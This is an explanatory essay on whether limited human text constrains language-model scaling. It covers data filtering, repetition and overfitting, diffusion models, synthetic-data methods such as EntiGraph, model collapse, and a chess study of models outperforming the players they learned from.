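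The result may not apply to leading models, since Llama 3 used about four million times as much computation. The researchers suspect that selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also point out that better recipes made much larger training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure. Still, there is some evidence that selection helps larger models too. In 2024, *DataComp-LM* filtered Common Crawl heavily and trained a model that performed about as well as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on an average of 53 tests, with 6.6 times less computation.

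Filters seem to work largely by removing bad text. A common kind compares each page with a reference set of good writing and keeps the pages that resemble it most. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) compared training on the pages selected this way with training on the reference set itself, which was large enough to use without repetition. The model trained on the selected pages scored 53.8%, while the one trained on the reference set scored 50.1%, so resemblance to the reference set doesn't fully explain why the filter helps.

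### How much should a filter remove?

The best way to filter or rewrite training text for a small model may not be the best for a large one. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues at Meta trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl text, 14 made by filtering and 9 by having a model rewrite pages. When they fitted Hoffmann's formula to each version separately, every constant changed. Text on which the loss fell faster with scale also tended to start from a higher loss, so the curves for different versions often crossed. At the amount of computation used for Llama 3.1, the most efficient ratio of tokens to parameters differed between versions by a factor of up to 182. The usual figure of 20 tokens per parameter therefore depends partly on the text that Hoffmann's team used.

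Ardalani and colleagues also report that removing exact duplicates cut the text by only 17% but made training 100 times more efficient. The 100-fold figure comes from extrapolating curves far beyond the training runs, and the FineWeb team got worse models when it removed more duplicates.

The most radical view is that a large enough model needs no filter. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest kept about half of the sample, and the strictest, made with the method behind *DataComp-LM*, kept 2.1%. They trained models on each version and on the unfiltered sample, making many passes over the text. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the four looser selections, and showed no sign of catching up.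 But models with 330 million parameters or more did best when trained on the unfiltered text, after enough training. The team measured loss on three cleaner collections, so this result can't be explained by the test text being equally messy.

Mohri and colleagues also added pages whose words they had shuffled into random order. With enough training, a large model, with 330 million parameters, predicted normal text better with these pages than without them. They suggest that such pages still show which words occur together. If someone scrambles "The capital of France is Paris", "France" and "Paris" still appear near each other. They explain the wider result by proposing that a large model can keep bad text from interfering with what it learns from good text, while a small one lacks the capacity to separate the two. Text that looks reliable but is false would still do harm, but in a brief check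 of pages on subjects such as astronomy and world religions, pages that supported the correct answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

This finding is impractical for now because it requires too much computation. The more text there is, the longer a model must train before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to all of Common Crawl before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens including duplicates, and estimate that skipping the filter would start to help at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

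Less extreme experiments suggest a compromise between using more text and repeating better text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared one pass over unfiltered text with 32 passes over a strictly filtered selection about a fortieth of the size. The model trained on unfiltered text did better, though the paper concludes that a moderate filter with some repetition would probably beat both. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found the opposite in German, which has far less text available. A model trained repeatedly on a small, information-rich selection stayed well ahead of one trained only on new pages from a random sample. The two results may not conflict, because the German models were small and were judged by test scores rather than loss. A strict filter can improve test scores when training compute is limited and still discard text that a larger model could use.

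The size of the remaining supply depends on how much web text is usable, and the estimate of 10% to 40% reflects the models and budgets of the time. If leading models could eventually learn from nearly all of it, the indexed web would offer about 14 times as many tokens as Qwen3's training set, rather than at most 6 times as many. However, developers have already collected and thrown away much of that extra text.

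### What a second reading is worth

Training on the same text again is nearly as good as training on new text at first, but the benefit soon shrinks. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for over a thousand passes. In one comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens each, one using only new text and the other using four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

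To describe how the benefit shrinks, they replaced the amount of text in Hoffmann's formula with an effective amount, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R is much smaller than R*, the formula gives almost U × (1 + R), so repeated text counts almost as much as new text. If R is very large, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches its upper limit, U × (1 + R*). Muennighoff and colleagues found R* to be about 15, so the limit is about 16 times the unique text.

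For Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, assuming for now that they are all unique, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 trillion | 36 trillion |
| 2 | 72 trillion | 71 trillion |
| 4 | 144 trillion | 134 trillion |
| 16 | 576 trillion | 377 trillion |
| 40 | 1,440 trillion | 536 trillion |
| No limit | No limit | 576 trillion |

Training on the same text four times would therefore help almost as much as having four times as much text. It would take about 15 passes to match the effect of having ten times as much.

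Qwen3's total probably already includes many repeats, though. If the model had trained on 9 trillion unique tokens four times each, that would have been equivalent to training on about 34 trillion new tokens, and further repetition could raise that to at most 144 trillion. The remaining gain would be only about fourfold, rather than sixteenfold.

Adding computer code can also help make up for a shortage of ordinary text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower average scores on 19 language tasks. On two of the tasks, including one that tests simple reasoning, adding any code made scores jump. The researchers think code may teach models to keep track of a changing situation over a long passage. Developers have trained models on large amounts of code for years, so they already have most of this gain.

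### When repetition does harm

Extra passes can make a model worse, although the formula assumes they never do. A model trained on the same passages too many times starts to memorise them, and its predictions of other text get worse, which is called overfitting. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for 44 passes, the loss on unseen text rose partway through. They left most such runs out of their fit, reasoning that a developer could stop earlier.

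Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added overfitting to the formula. They trained hundreds of models with between 15 million and a billion parameters, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are Hoffmann's, with every repeat counted as new text. The last term is the harm from overfitting, and the constant P sets its size. The harm grows with the number of repeats and model size, and shrinks with more unique text. Even this version fitted the measured losses much better than the earlier formula, including those Muennighoff's team had published.

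The new law also led to a better model. Lovelace and colleagues set a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and 500 million unique tokens, then used each law to choose a model's size and the number of passes over the data. Muennighoff's law gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the trained model had a perplexity of 19.3. The new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model had a lower perplexity of 17.7.

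If large models overfit sooner, leading developers may gain much less from repetition than the sixteenfold limit suggests. Qin and colleagues, who refitted Hoffmann's formula as described earlier, also measured the value of repeats. They found that R* was not a constant, but fell as models grew and as the number of unique tokens per parameter rose:

R* = K × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

Here D is the amount of unique text and K is a constant, about 56,000. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, R* is about 4. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and 36 trillion unique tokens, it is only 0.15, so repeating the text endlessly would help only as much as adding 15% more unique text. This prediction could be far off, because the model is 3,000 times larger than any trained in the study. But it shows how much the case for repetition depends on small models.

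Evidence on model design supports the same conclusion. Many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. According to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, such models overfit to repeated text more than ordinary models do. The German results are an exception, since *Repetition over Diversity* suggests that larger models may keep benefiting from a good selection for longer. But the largest model in that study had only a billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about leading models.

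Developers cannot easily use small trials to choose a mixture of sources for a full training run. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a small but excellent source might appear only once in a short test run but dozens of times in the full run. A mixture that looked good in the test could then lead to overfitting.

### Unlimited computation, fixed text

Better training methods can postpone overfitting. The main one is weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly towards zero at every step. A pattern that appears throughout the text is reinforced often enough to withstand the shrinking, while one that helps with only a single passage tends to fade, so the model memorises less. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times stronger than usual reduced their overfitting constant by about 70%.

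In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from a fixed set of text if computation were unlimited. They started with 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, extra passes over the text and extra parameters both eventually made the model worse, even when the team chose the best number of passes for each model size. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual, performance kept improving as model size increased.

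They then trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that several clues in a text may each be enough to predict the next word. A single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones.

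| Method | Lowest loss | Equivalent increase in text, best model trained | Equivalent increase, estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, best number of passes | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 (estimated) | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay and averaging | 3.17 (estimated) | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The estimated limits assume infinitely large models and, in the last row, infinitely many of them, so the measured figures are more trustworthy. Both sets of gains are in addition to any gains from repeating the text, because the standard models had already trained on it several times.

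Running several models for every prediction takes a lot of compute, but a single model can keep most of the gain. Kim and colleagues trained one small model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by eight models, and it kept 83% of the improvement. Models with lower loss also did better on three question-answering tests, where the best group of averaged models beat the best standard model by 9% on average.

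In mathematics, the gain looked larger. The team trained eight copies of an existing Llama model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Averaging the copies together gave a mean score of 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the previously published settings. They describe this as making the text 17.5 times as effective, but part of the advantage came from using eight models instead of one, since a single copy trained on the 4 billion tokens with better settings scored 35.8%.

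The main experiments used between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the gains stayed roughly constant over that range. Qwen3's training set, at 36 trillion tokens, is over 20,000 times larger than the largest of these. The best group in the main experiment had five models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, or seven parameters per token of text. At the same ratio, a developer with 36 trillion tokens would need five models with about 250 trillion parameters each. Training them for 16 passes, as Kim's settings imply, would take about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is about as much as training one model efficiently on a hundred times more text. In their present form, these methods therefore replace a shortage of text with an equally serious shortage of computation.

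More unique text also seems to help larger models more, even after careful tuning. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) compared models trained on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens and found that the penalty for having less text grew with model size, contrary to Hoffmann's formula. Making models larger to get more out of old text may therefore also increase how much they would gain from new text.

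### Models that fill in the blanks

Some researchers think diffusion language models would learn more from limited text than ordinary language models, which always predict the next token from the ones before it. To train a diffusion model, the training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from a few to nearly all, and the model has to restore them using the words on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same passage keeps providing new exercises.

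This makes diffusion models very tolerant of repetition. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used over 21,000 training runs to estimate when extra passes begin to do harm. For a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion unique tokens, the estimate is about 1,100 passes, extrapolated from training sets of up to about 260 billion tokens. That training would take about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice what Llama 3 used, for a much smaller model. With only one pass over the text, diffusion models do best with two to five times as much text as ordinary models given the same computation.

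A model can train on the same text a thousand times without getting worse, yet learn little from most of those passes, so the important comparison is the final loss. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models outperformed ordinary ones when text was scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with 257 million parameters, 100 million tokens and the usual weak weight decay. The diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. This small difference does not show that ordinary models are better, because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on the model's loss. But most of the reported advantage of diffusion came from comparing it with ordinary models that were overfitting.

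Hiding words still seems to help a little. When Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on passages with some words hidden as well as on the complete text, the loss fell at every model size they tried. They estimate that the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. Much of it came from predicting common words after unusual ones, such as rare names or a mixture of scripts, so the models had become better at handling difficult context without seeing any new text.

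### What a tenfold gain would change

On the most optimistic figures, repetition and better training could together make old text as useful as ten times the amount. By Hoffmann's formula, that would lower the loss by 0.031 nats with the published constants or 0.013 with the refitted ones. A hundred times more new text would lower it by 0.048 or 0.019, so a developer could get about two thirds of that improvement without collecting any new text. The claim that little text remains would then be a much weaker argument against further progress.

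The claim about resemblance would matter more, because repeating text adds no new subjects. Extra passes might help a model learn a fact that appears in ten documents, but not one that appears in none. Effective tokens are a measure of average loss, so two training sets with the same effective size can differ greatly in how many subjects they cover.

Models could still gain new abilities from old text, since it contains skills they have not yet learned. If repeated examples counted as much as new ones in Michaud's theory of separate skills, a tenfold gain would let a model learn about five times as many skills, while a hundredfold increase in new text would let it learn 27 times as many. But repeated examples may count for less, especially for rare skills. A model that sees the same three examples of a method ten times may memorise them without learning the method, whereas thirty different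 examples would be harder to memorise and would make the method more useful to learn.

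## Can synthetic text add anything its sources lacked?

A developer can have a model write new training text instead of collecting more human writing. Any facts about the world in this synthetic text must come from the model, its prompts, or something else outside the model. Even without new facts, the text can improve a model, because models learn only part of what their training text contains.

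### The information objection

Suppose a developer trains a model on all existing human text and nothing else, then has it write a hundred times as much. Anything true the model writes about the world must come from that text, the prompts or a lucky guess. Random choices make the output more varied but add no evidence about the world.

Information theory makes this exact. Let W be the state of the world, K everything that the model's parameters and the prompts contain, and S the synthetic text. If S depends on the world only through K, then

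I(W; S) ≤ I(W; K)

The mutual information I(W; S) measures how much reading synthetic text S reduces uncertainty about the world W. If S is generated only from a set of source documents D, then I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D), however long S is. This result is the data processing inequality. If no source document mentions a certain village, a trillion synthetic tokens about it will contain only guesses.

However, the inequality describes an ideal reader, who draws every conclusion the evidence supports. A railway timetable that gives departure and journey times already contains the arrival times, but printing them saves passengers from working them out. Synthetic text can likewise spell out what its sources only imply, or restate a fact in twenty ways for a model that would not learn it from a single phrasing.

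The value of synthetic text also depends on which model writes it. A small model trained on a larger model's output can learn facts from text that only the larger model was trained on. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to generate training text, so the objection is more serious for the leading models.

### Rewriting web pages

The simplest method is to ask a model to rewrite a web page in another style. The wording changes, but the facts should stay the same.

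Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested this with over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages from Common Crawl, either in clear, encyclopedia-like English or as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from the crawl. They then compared different mixtures with Common Crawl alone:

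| Training text | Result compared with Common Crawl alone |
|---|---|
| One third rewritten pages | Same loss reached 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of text |
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |
| Textbooks only | Much worse |

Models usually did best when rewritten text made up about 30% of the mixture. It is not clear why mixing works so well. Rewritten text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than the crawl, which may explain why it did not help on its own. But models trained only on the crawl did worse than models trained on the mixture, even though the crawl's word frequencies were the closest to those of the test text.

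The speed-up may be smaller for leading developers. Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text, so a good filter might have achieved some of the same gain. They also found that a high share of synthetic text worked less well for larger models, and that text rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than text rewritten by one with 8 billion.

Training a model on rewritten text seems to work better than repeating the original. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compares the two methods using models with 400 million parameters and at most about a billion tokens of human text. In one comparison, a model trained repeatedly on the same text until it stopped improving averaged 47.3% on nine tests, while one trained on rewritten versions averaged 49.1%. The paper equates this gain to having 2.3 times as much text,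 which is useful but far less than a hundredfold increase.

Several large developers now rely on some form of rewriting. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities, lists releases from Kimi, MiniMax and NVIDIA among the examples.

### Turning 265 texts into 455 million tokens

Repeatedly rewriting the same document soon stops helping. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduced EntiGraph, which produces more varied text by writing about the connections within a document.

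EntiGraph first has a model list the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document. The model then receives the document again, along with two or three of those entities, and writes about how they are related. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short document can produce many prompts.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to expand 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, 350 times as many. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the expanded text and tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the originals.

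| Model and available material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, no extra training | 39.5% |
| Llama 3, trained on EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| Llama 3, searching the originals | 60.4% |
| Llama 3, trained on EntiGraph text and searching the originals | 62.6% |
| GPT-4, from memory | 51.3% |
| GPT-4, given the right document | 86.1% |

Training on the synthetic text gave Llama 3 about 80% of the improvement it got from searching the original documents. GPT-4's own memory can't fully explain this, because GPT-4 scored lower when it answered without the documents. Accuracy also rose by about the same number of points each time the amount of synthetic text was multiplied by the same factor.

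The form of the text mattered a lot. Training on the original documents alone made Llama 3 slightly worse than before. Ordinary rewriting helped much less than EntiGraph, and the researchers stopped the rewriting at 38 million tokens because the gap was already clear.

This matters for rare knowledge because, as Kandpal's study showed, models learn a fact far better when thousands of documents mention it than when only ten do. EntiGraph may supply some of that variety from a single source. A developer might then gain a lot from a small set of company records or specialist manuals, even if adding them directly would barely enlarge the training set.

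### How far can expansion go?

Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model in which knowledge is a network of links between entities. If one passage connects A to B and another connects B to C, a model trained on both may still not learn how A relates to C. EntiGraph can write out that missing connection. After t rounds of writing, the share of all possible links that the trained model has learned is approximately

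p + C × (1 − Σ μ_k (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share stated directly in the source, and C is the share that can be added by following chains of links. The additional links fall into groups numbered k. Group k contains a fraction μ_k of these links, and a_k is the chance that one round of writing adds any particular link in the group. Links with a high a_k appear early and the rest take much longer, so progress slows. The formula fits the measured accuracies well.

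As t grows, the sum shrinks to zero and the share learned levels off at p + C. For example, if each entity in a very large random network has two outgoing links on average, chains of links connect about 63% of all ordered pairs. More synthetic text cannot recover the other 37%, because nothing in the source connects those pairs. The simple model assumes that a language model memorises links without working out new ones, so it probably underestimates what a strong model could learn from the original text.

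*It's All Training* tests expansion on a larger scale. The researchers expanded almost 59,000 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens, into a collection of nearly 80 billion tokens called SYNTH. They then trained models on SYNTH without any human-written web text. A model with 600 million parameters scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise similar models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs, even after those two received extra training in answering questions.

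Some of that advantage came from other models rather than from Wikipedia. The researchers used a leading language model to help train the two models that wrote SYNTH's questions and answers, so SYNTH also contains skills and knowledge that those models had learned elsewhere. The 600-million-parameter model still did much worse than comparable models on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which expanding a few subjects a thousandfold does not provide.

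SYNTH also includes reasoning written out before each answer. When the researchers trained the same model again without it, accuracy fell only from 42.2% to 41.8% on multiple-choice tests, but from 24.3% to 22.0% on questions where the model had to write its own answer. Recall of facts barely changed, while scores on a test of truthfulness and a test of reasoning about nuclear science each fell by about 9 or 10 points. The written reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model use its knowledge more than it added new facts.

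### Keeping only what passes a check

A model can write convincing reasoning that is wrong. In mathematics and programming, developers can catch many mistakes by comparing answers with known results or running the code. They can have a model make many attempts, keep the ones that pass, and train a model on those. Reinforcement learning can use the same checks without first turning the successful attempts into pretraining text.

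The result of a check is extra information because it does not come from the model. If an attempt passes with probability q, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Checking whether an attempt passes gives one bit of information on average when the chance of passing, q, is one half, but only 0.08 bits when q is 1%. Very hard tasks therefore provide information slowly, because most attempts fail and each failure is expected. Failed attempts also use computation, even though the developer keeps only the passes.

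Some checks add facts about the world, while others mainly save the model from having to work something out. Running a program can reveal behavior that the software's documentation may not mention. A proof checker's verdict follows from the rules of logic, so an ideal reader could have predicted it, but a language model often can't and can therefore learn from proofs that pass.

The researchers controlled the answers in SYNTH's arithmetic exercises by taking about 3,000 problem templates, replacing the numbers with random ones and recalculating the solutions. This can produce a huge number of exercises, but they all follow the same few thousand patterns. The comparison with web text tested SYNTH as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the arithmetic exercises helped.

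Developers also generate more ambitious technical material. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mixture that includes corrected solutions to existing problems, as well as new problems with solutions. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic code reviews, tests and translations between programming languages, and reports that this material usefully complements ordinary code, especially for smaller models. Neither result shows how much checking the synthetic material helped, though code is easier to check than most prose.

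The most striking success comes from games. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without any human games, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in AI Snake Oil. The programs used a great deal of computation to choose good moves, trained a neural network on the resulting games, and used the improved network to produce better games. The rules determined who had won, so the programs did not need human examples to tell good play from bad.

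Narayanan and Kapoor think this approach could help with programming, but that programming will be an exception because tasks such as translation have no equally clear test of success. Even where a check exists, it can accept bad work, since a mathematical answer may be right for the wrong reason and a faulty program may pass incomplete tests. The selected text will also contain mostly easy problems unless developers correct for this. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, equal numbers of attempts will produce 90 times as many good solutions to the first, and problems the model never solves will contribute none.

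### Why repeated training on model output can fail

Without outside checks, models that train on one another's output can get steadily worse, a process called model collapse. Rare material usually disappears first. If a word makes up a fraction q of the text and a model writes M words, the chance that the word never appears is (1 − q)^M, treating each word as an independent draw. For a word expected to appear once, this is about 37%. A new model trained only on output that lacks the word can't learn it, and neither can its successors.

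*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analysed this process mathematically for simple word distributions and found that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A word that occurred 100 times would last about ten times as long as one that occurred 10 times. This would be a serious problem for the rare knowledge that more human text is most likely to add.

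Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, demonstrated the problem with an existing 125-million-parameter language model. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, and trained the next model on the continuations. When they kept no original text after the first round, perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28 over several rounds. Loss therefore rose by 0.34 nats, several times more than a hundred times more human text is predicted to lower it, though the two figures come from different models and test text.

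One example began with a passage about medieval church towers, and by the fifth round the model was writing about something translated into more than 100 languages. But the experiment made it easy for unusual text to disappear, because the program searched for highly probable continuations. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round and trained for longer, the model got only slightly worse.

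In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained new models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote another collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones as training data for the next model, loss rose from round to round. When the researchers added them to all the earlier stories instead, loss stayed the same or fell.

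The larger training set was not the whole reason. Using an equally large amount of purely synthetic text still made the models worse, though more slowly. The researchers also proved a similar result for simple linear models. At round i, a newly added batch is only 1/i of all the accumulated data, so its contribution to the squared error is about 1/i² of the first batch's. The table compares the total error from each method in units of the first round's error:

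| Rounds | Replace the old data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

The last limit is π²/6, the sum of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) also supports using the original data together with all the data generated later.

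Keeping human text prevents runaway error in these tests, but models may still lose information. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, which use simple language and contain few rare facts that a model could lose. In another experiment, on pictures of faces, error rose slowly even though the researchers kept the original images, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

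*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its mathematical setting, synthetic data continues to harm a model unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* means a persistent disadvantage compared with the same amount of real data. For a developer who has run out of good human text, the more useful comparison is between adding synthetic text and adding nothing.

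Keeping the human text is also much closer to actual practice than replacing it. Developers have old crawls, books and code, and they can have models rewrite human-written pages instead of continuing their own output. They also filter what the models write. The live web could still become a worse source as human pages vanish and machine-written ones multiply. *Position* (2025) points out that the share of real data can approach zero even if nobody deletes any of it. A developer with a good archive can counter this by giving the human text more weight.

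Kang and colleagues' results also suggest that the type of synthetic text matters. They found no sign of collapse from a single round of training on rewritten pages, but their textbook-style text caused losses similar to those the theory predicts. They did not test whether many rounds of training on rewritten text would cause collapse.

### Are developers using it to increase volume?

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they did not think developers were using, or could use, synthetic text to increase the volume of training data. They thought developers used it to fill particular gaps and improve models in areas such as mathematics, code and languages with little text. They gave the example of NVIDIA's Nemotron 340B, a model intended largely for generating alignment data.

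Later disclosures contradict the claim about volume. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes generating over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a 20-trillion-token mixture. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, 1 trillion multilingual and 0.8 trillion code. The largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion tokens from the mixture.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that about 10 trillion of its 22 trillion pretraining tokens, or 45%, were synthetic. Much of the released data consists of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning or planning, so Narayanan and Kapoor were right that developers would use synthetic text to fill gaps. But 10 trillion tokens is also two thirds the size of Llama 3's entire training set, and Llama 3 was already in use when they wrote.

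*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explicitly gives increasing volume as a reason for rewriting text. The developers had about 27 trillion unique tokens but trained on more than 30 trillion. A strict filter had left them repeating the best text too often, so they rewrote text to expand "the amount of usable training signal".

These reports don't establish how much the synthetic text improved the models. The largest K2-Horizon model was competitive with other open models, and did best on programming and tasks that use software tools but was weaker on expert-level science. Its design and later training also affected those results, and the K2 Team still used a web-heavy mixture. The leading closed models may use more synthetic text or less.

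Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore wrong about volume, but they had a stronger case when they doubted that "mindless generation" would work as well as more good human text. The successful methods start from human documents, mix synthetic text with human writing, or use carefully designed prompts. When the SYNTH researchers only rotated the instructions given to one model, it produced questions that were too similar. They had to vary the type of question, difficulty, intended reader, language, style and kind of answer separately.

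### What replaces the shortage of text?

Synthetic text removes the limit on the number of tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model could generate the 3,600 trillion tokens in the hundredfold example with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, since writing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. That is only 1.5 times the computation used to train Llama 3, though it excludes the computation needed to read source documents and filter out bad output. Training a large model efficiently on all that text would still take about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, the same as with human text.

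Those tokens also wouldn't be equivalent to a hundred times more human writing. If they came from pages that developers already have, they might help a model learn rare facts and make connections, but they would cover no subject missing from both the pages and the model that wrote them. The 2.3-fold gain from rewriting and the upper limit on EntiGraph suggest that the benefit would run out long before the supply of tokens did.

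New source text would therefore become more valuable, even in small amounts. A billion dollars might buy a developer 67 billion tokens from paid writers. If the developer could expand them 350-fold, as EntiGraph did with a much smaller collection, the result would be 23 trillion tokens, almost two thirds the size of Qwen3's training set. The developer would have to choose writers who knew something the model didn't, and the expanded text would still contain only what could be worked out from their writing and the generating model's existing knowledge.

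In mathematics and programming, automated checks can let models learn things their source text lacked, and developers can run these checks as often as their computing budget allows. In history or medicine, a computer usually cannot decide whether a new claim is true. Someone has to find another document or examine another patient, because more text from a model cannot replace that evidence.

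## Is there a ceiling on what predicting human text can teach?

A model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it. Chess models have outplayed every person whose games they learned from, and predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. But some abilities may be impossible to learn from any amount of text, and critics disagree about which ones and why.

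### The imitation argument

The blog post *On AI Scaling* argues for a ceiling using chess ratings, where a higher number means a stronger player. If a model learns from moves by players rated 2000, its rating approaches 2000. If it then trains on games by players rated 1000, its play drops to their level. Training on a mixture of the two puts it somewhere in between. By the same reasoning, a model of human text approaches the level of its writers, and a hundred times more text from similar writers would bring it only a little closer.

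According to a footnote in the post, a model might play above 2000 for a while during training, but further training on the same games would probably bring it back down. The post does not apply this limit to models that learn from games against themselves or from checked programs and proofs.

The argument is correct for a model that copies people exactly. Suppose any of k players is equally likely to have made the move in position x, and f_i(y|x) is the probability that player i chooses move y. A model that predicts the games as well as possible learns the average of the players' probabilities:

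f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × Σ f_i(y|x)

If the model picks its moves with these probabilities, they will be as good on average as the players' moves, and so no better on average than the best player's. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this and then shows how a model can do better.

### A chess model that beat its teachers

A program can adjust a model's learned probabilities before choosing an output. Most language models have a setting for this called temperature, written τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, while near zero the model almost always picks the most probable option. Suppose a model gives the best move a probability of 40% and two bad moves 30% each. At a temperature of 0.1, it plays the best move about 90% of the time.

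Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games selected from a collection of about a billion on Lichess, a free chess site. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received the moves and result of each game as a string of characters, but not the rules, the board or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

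At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, while the third model did no better than its limit of 1500. The weakest model's improvement was large, since a player rated 1500 would normally take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. The ratings are not perfectly comparable, because the people earned theirs against other players and the models earned theirs against a program.

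Choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote among the players. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder gets many votes, so the good move gets the most. Lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This suggests that most of the gain came from avoiding a few serious mistakes.

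The method fails when most people make the same mistake. If 60 out of 100 players fall into a particular trap, the majority vote picks the same mistake. This may be why the third model did not play better than the players it learned from, whose moves in common positions varied less than the weaker players' moves did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that random errors alone don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000.

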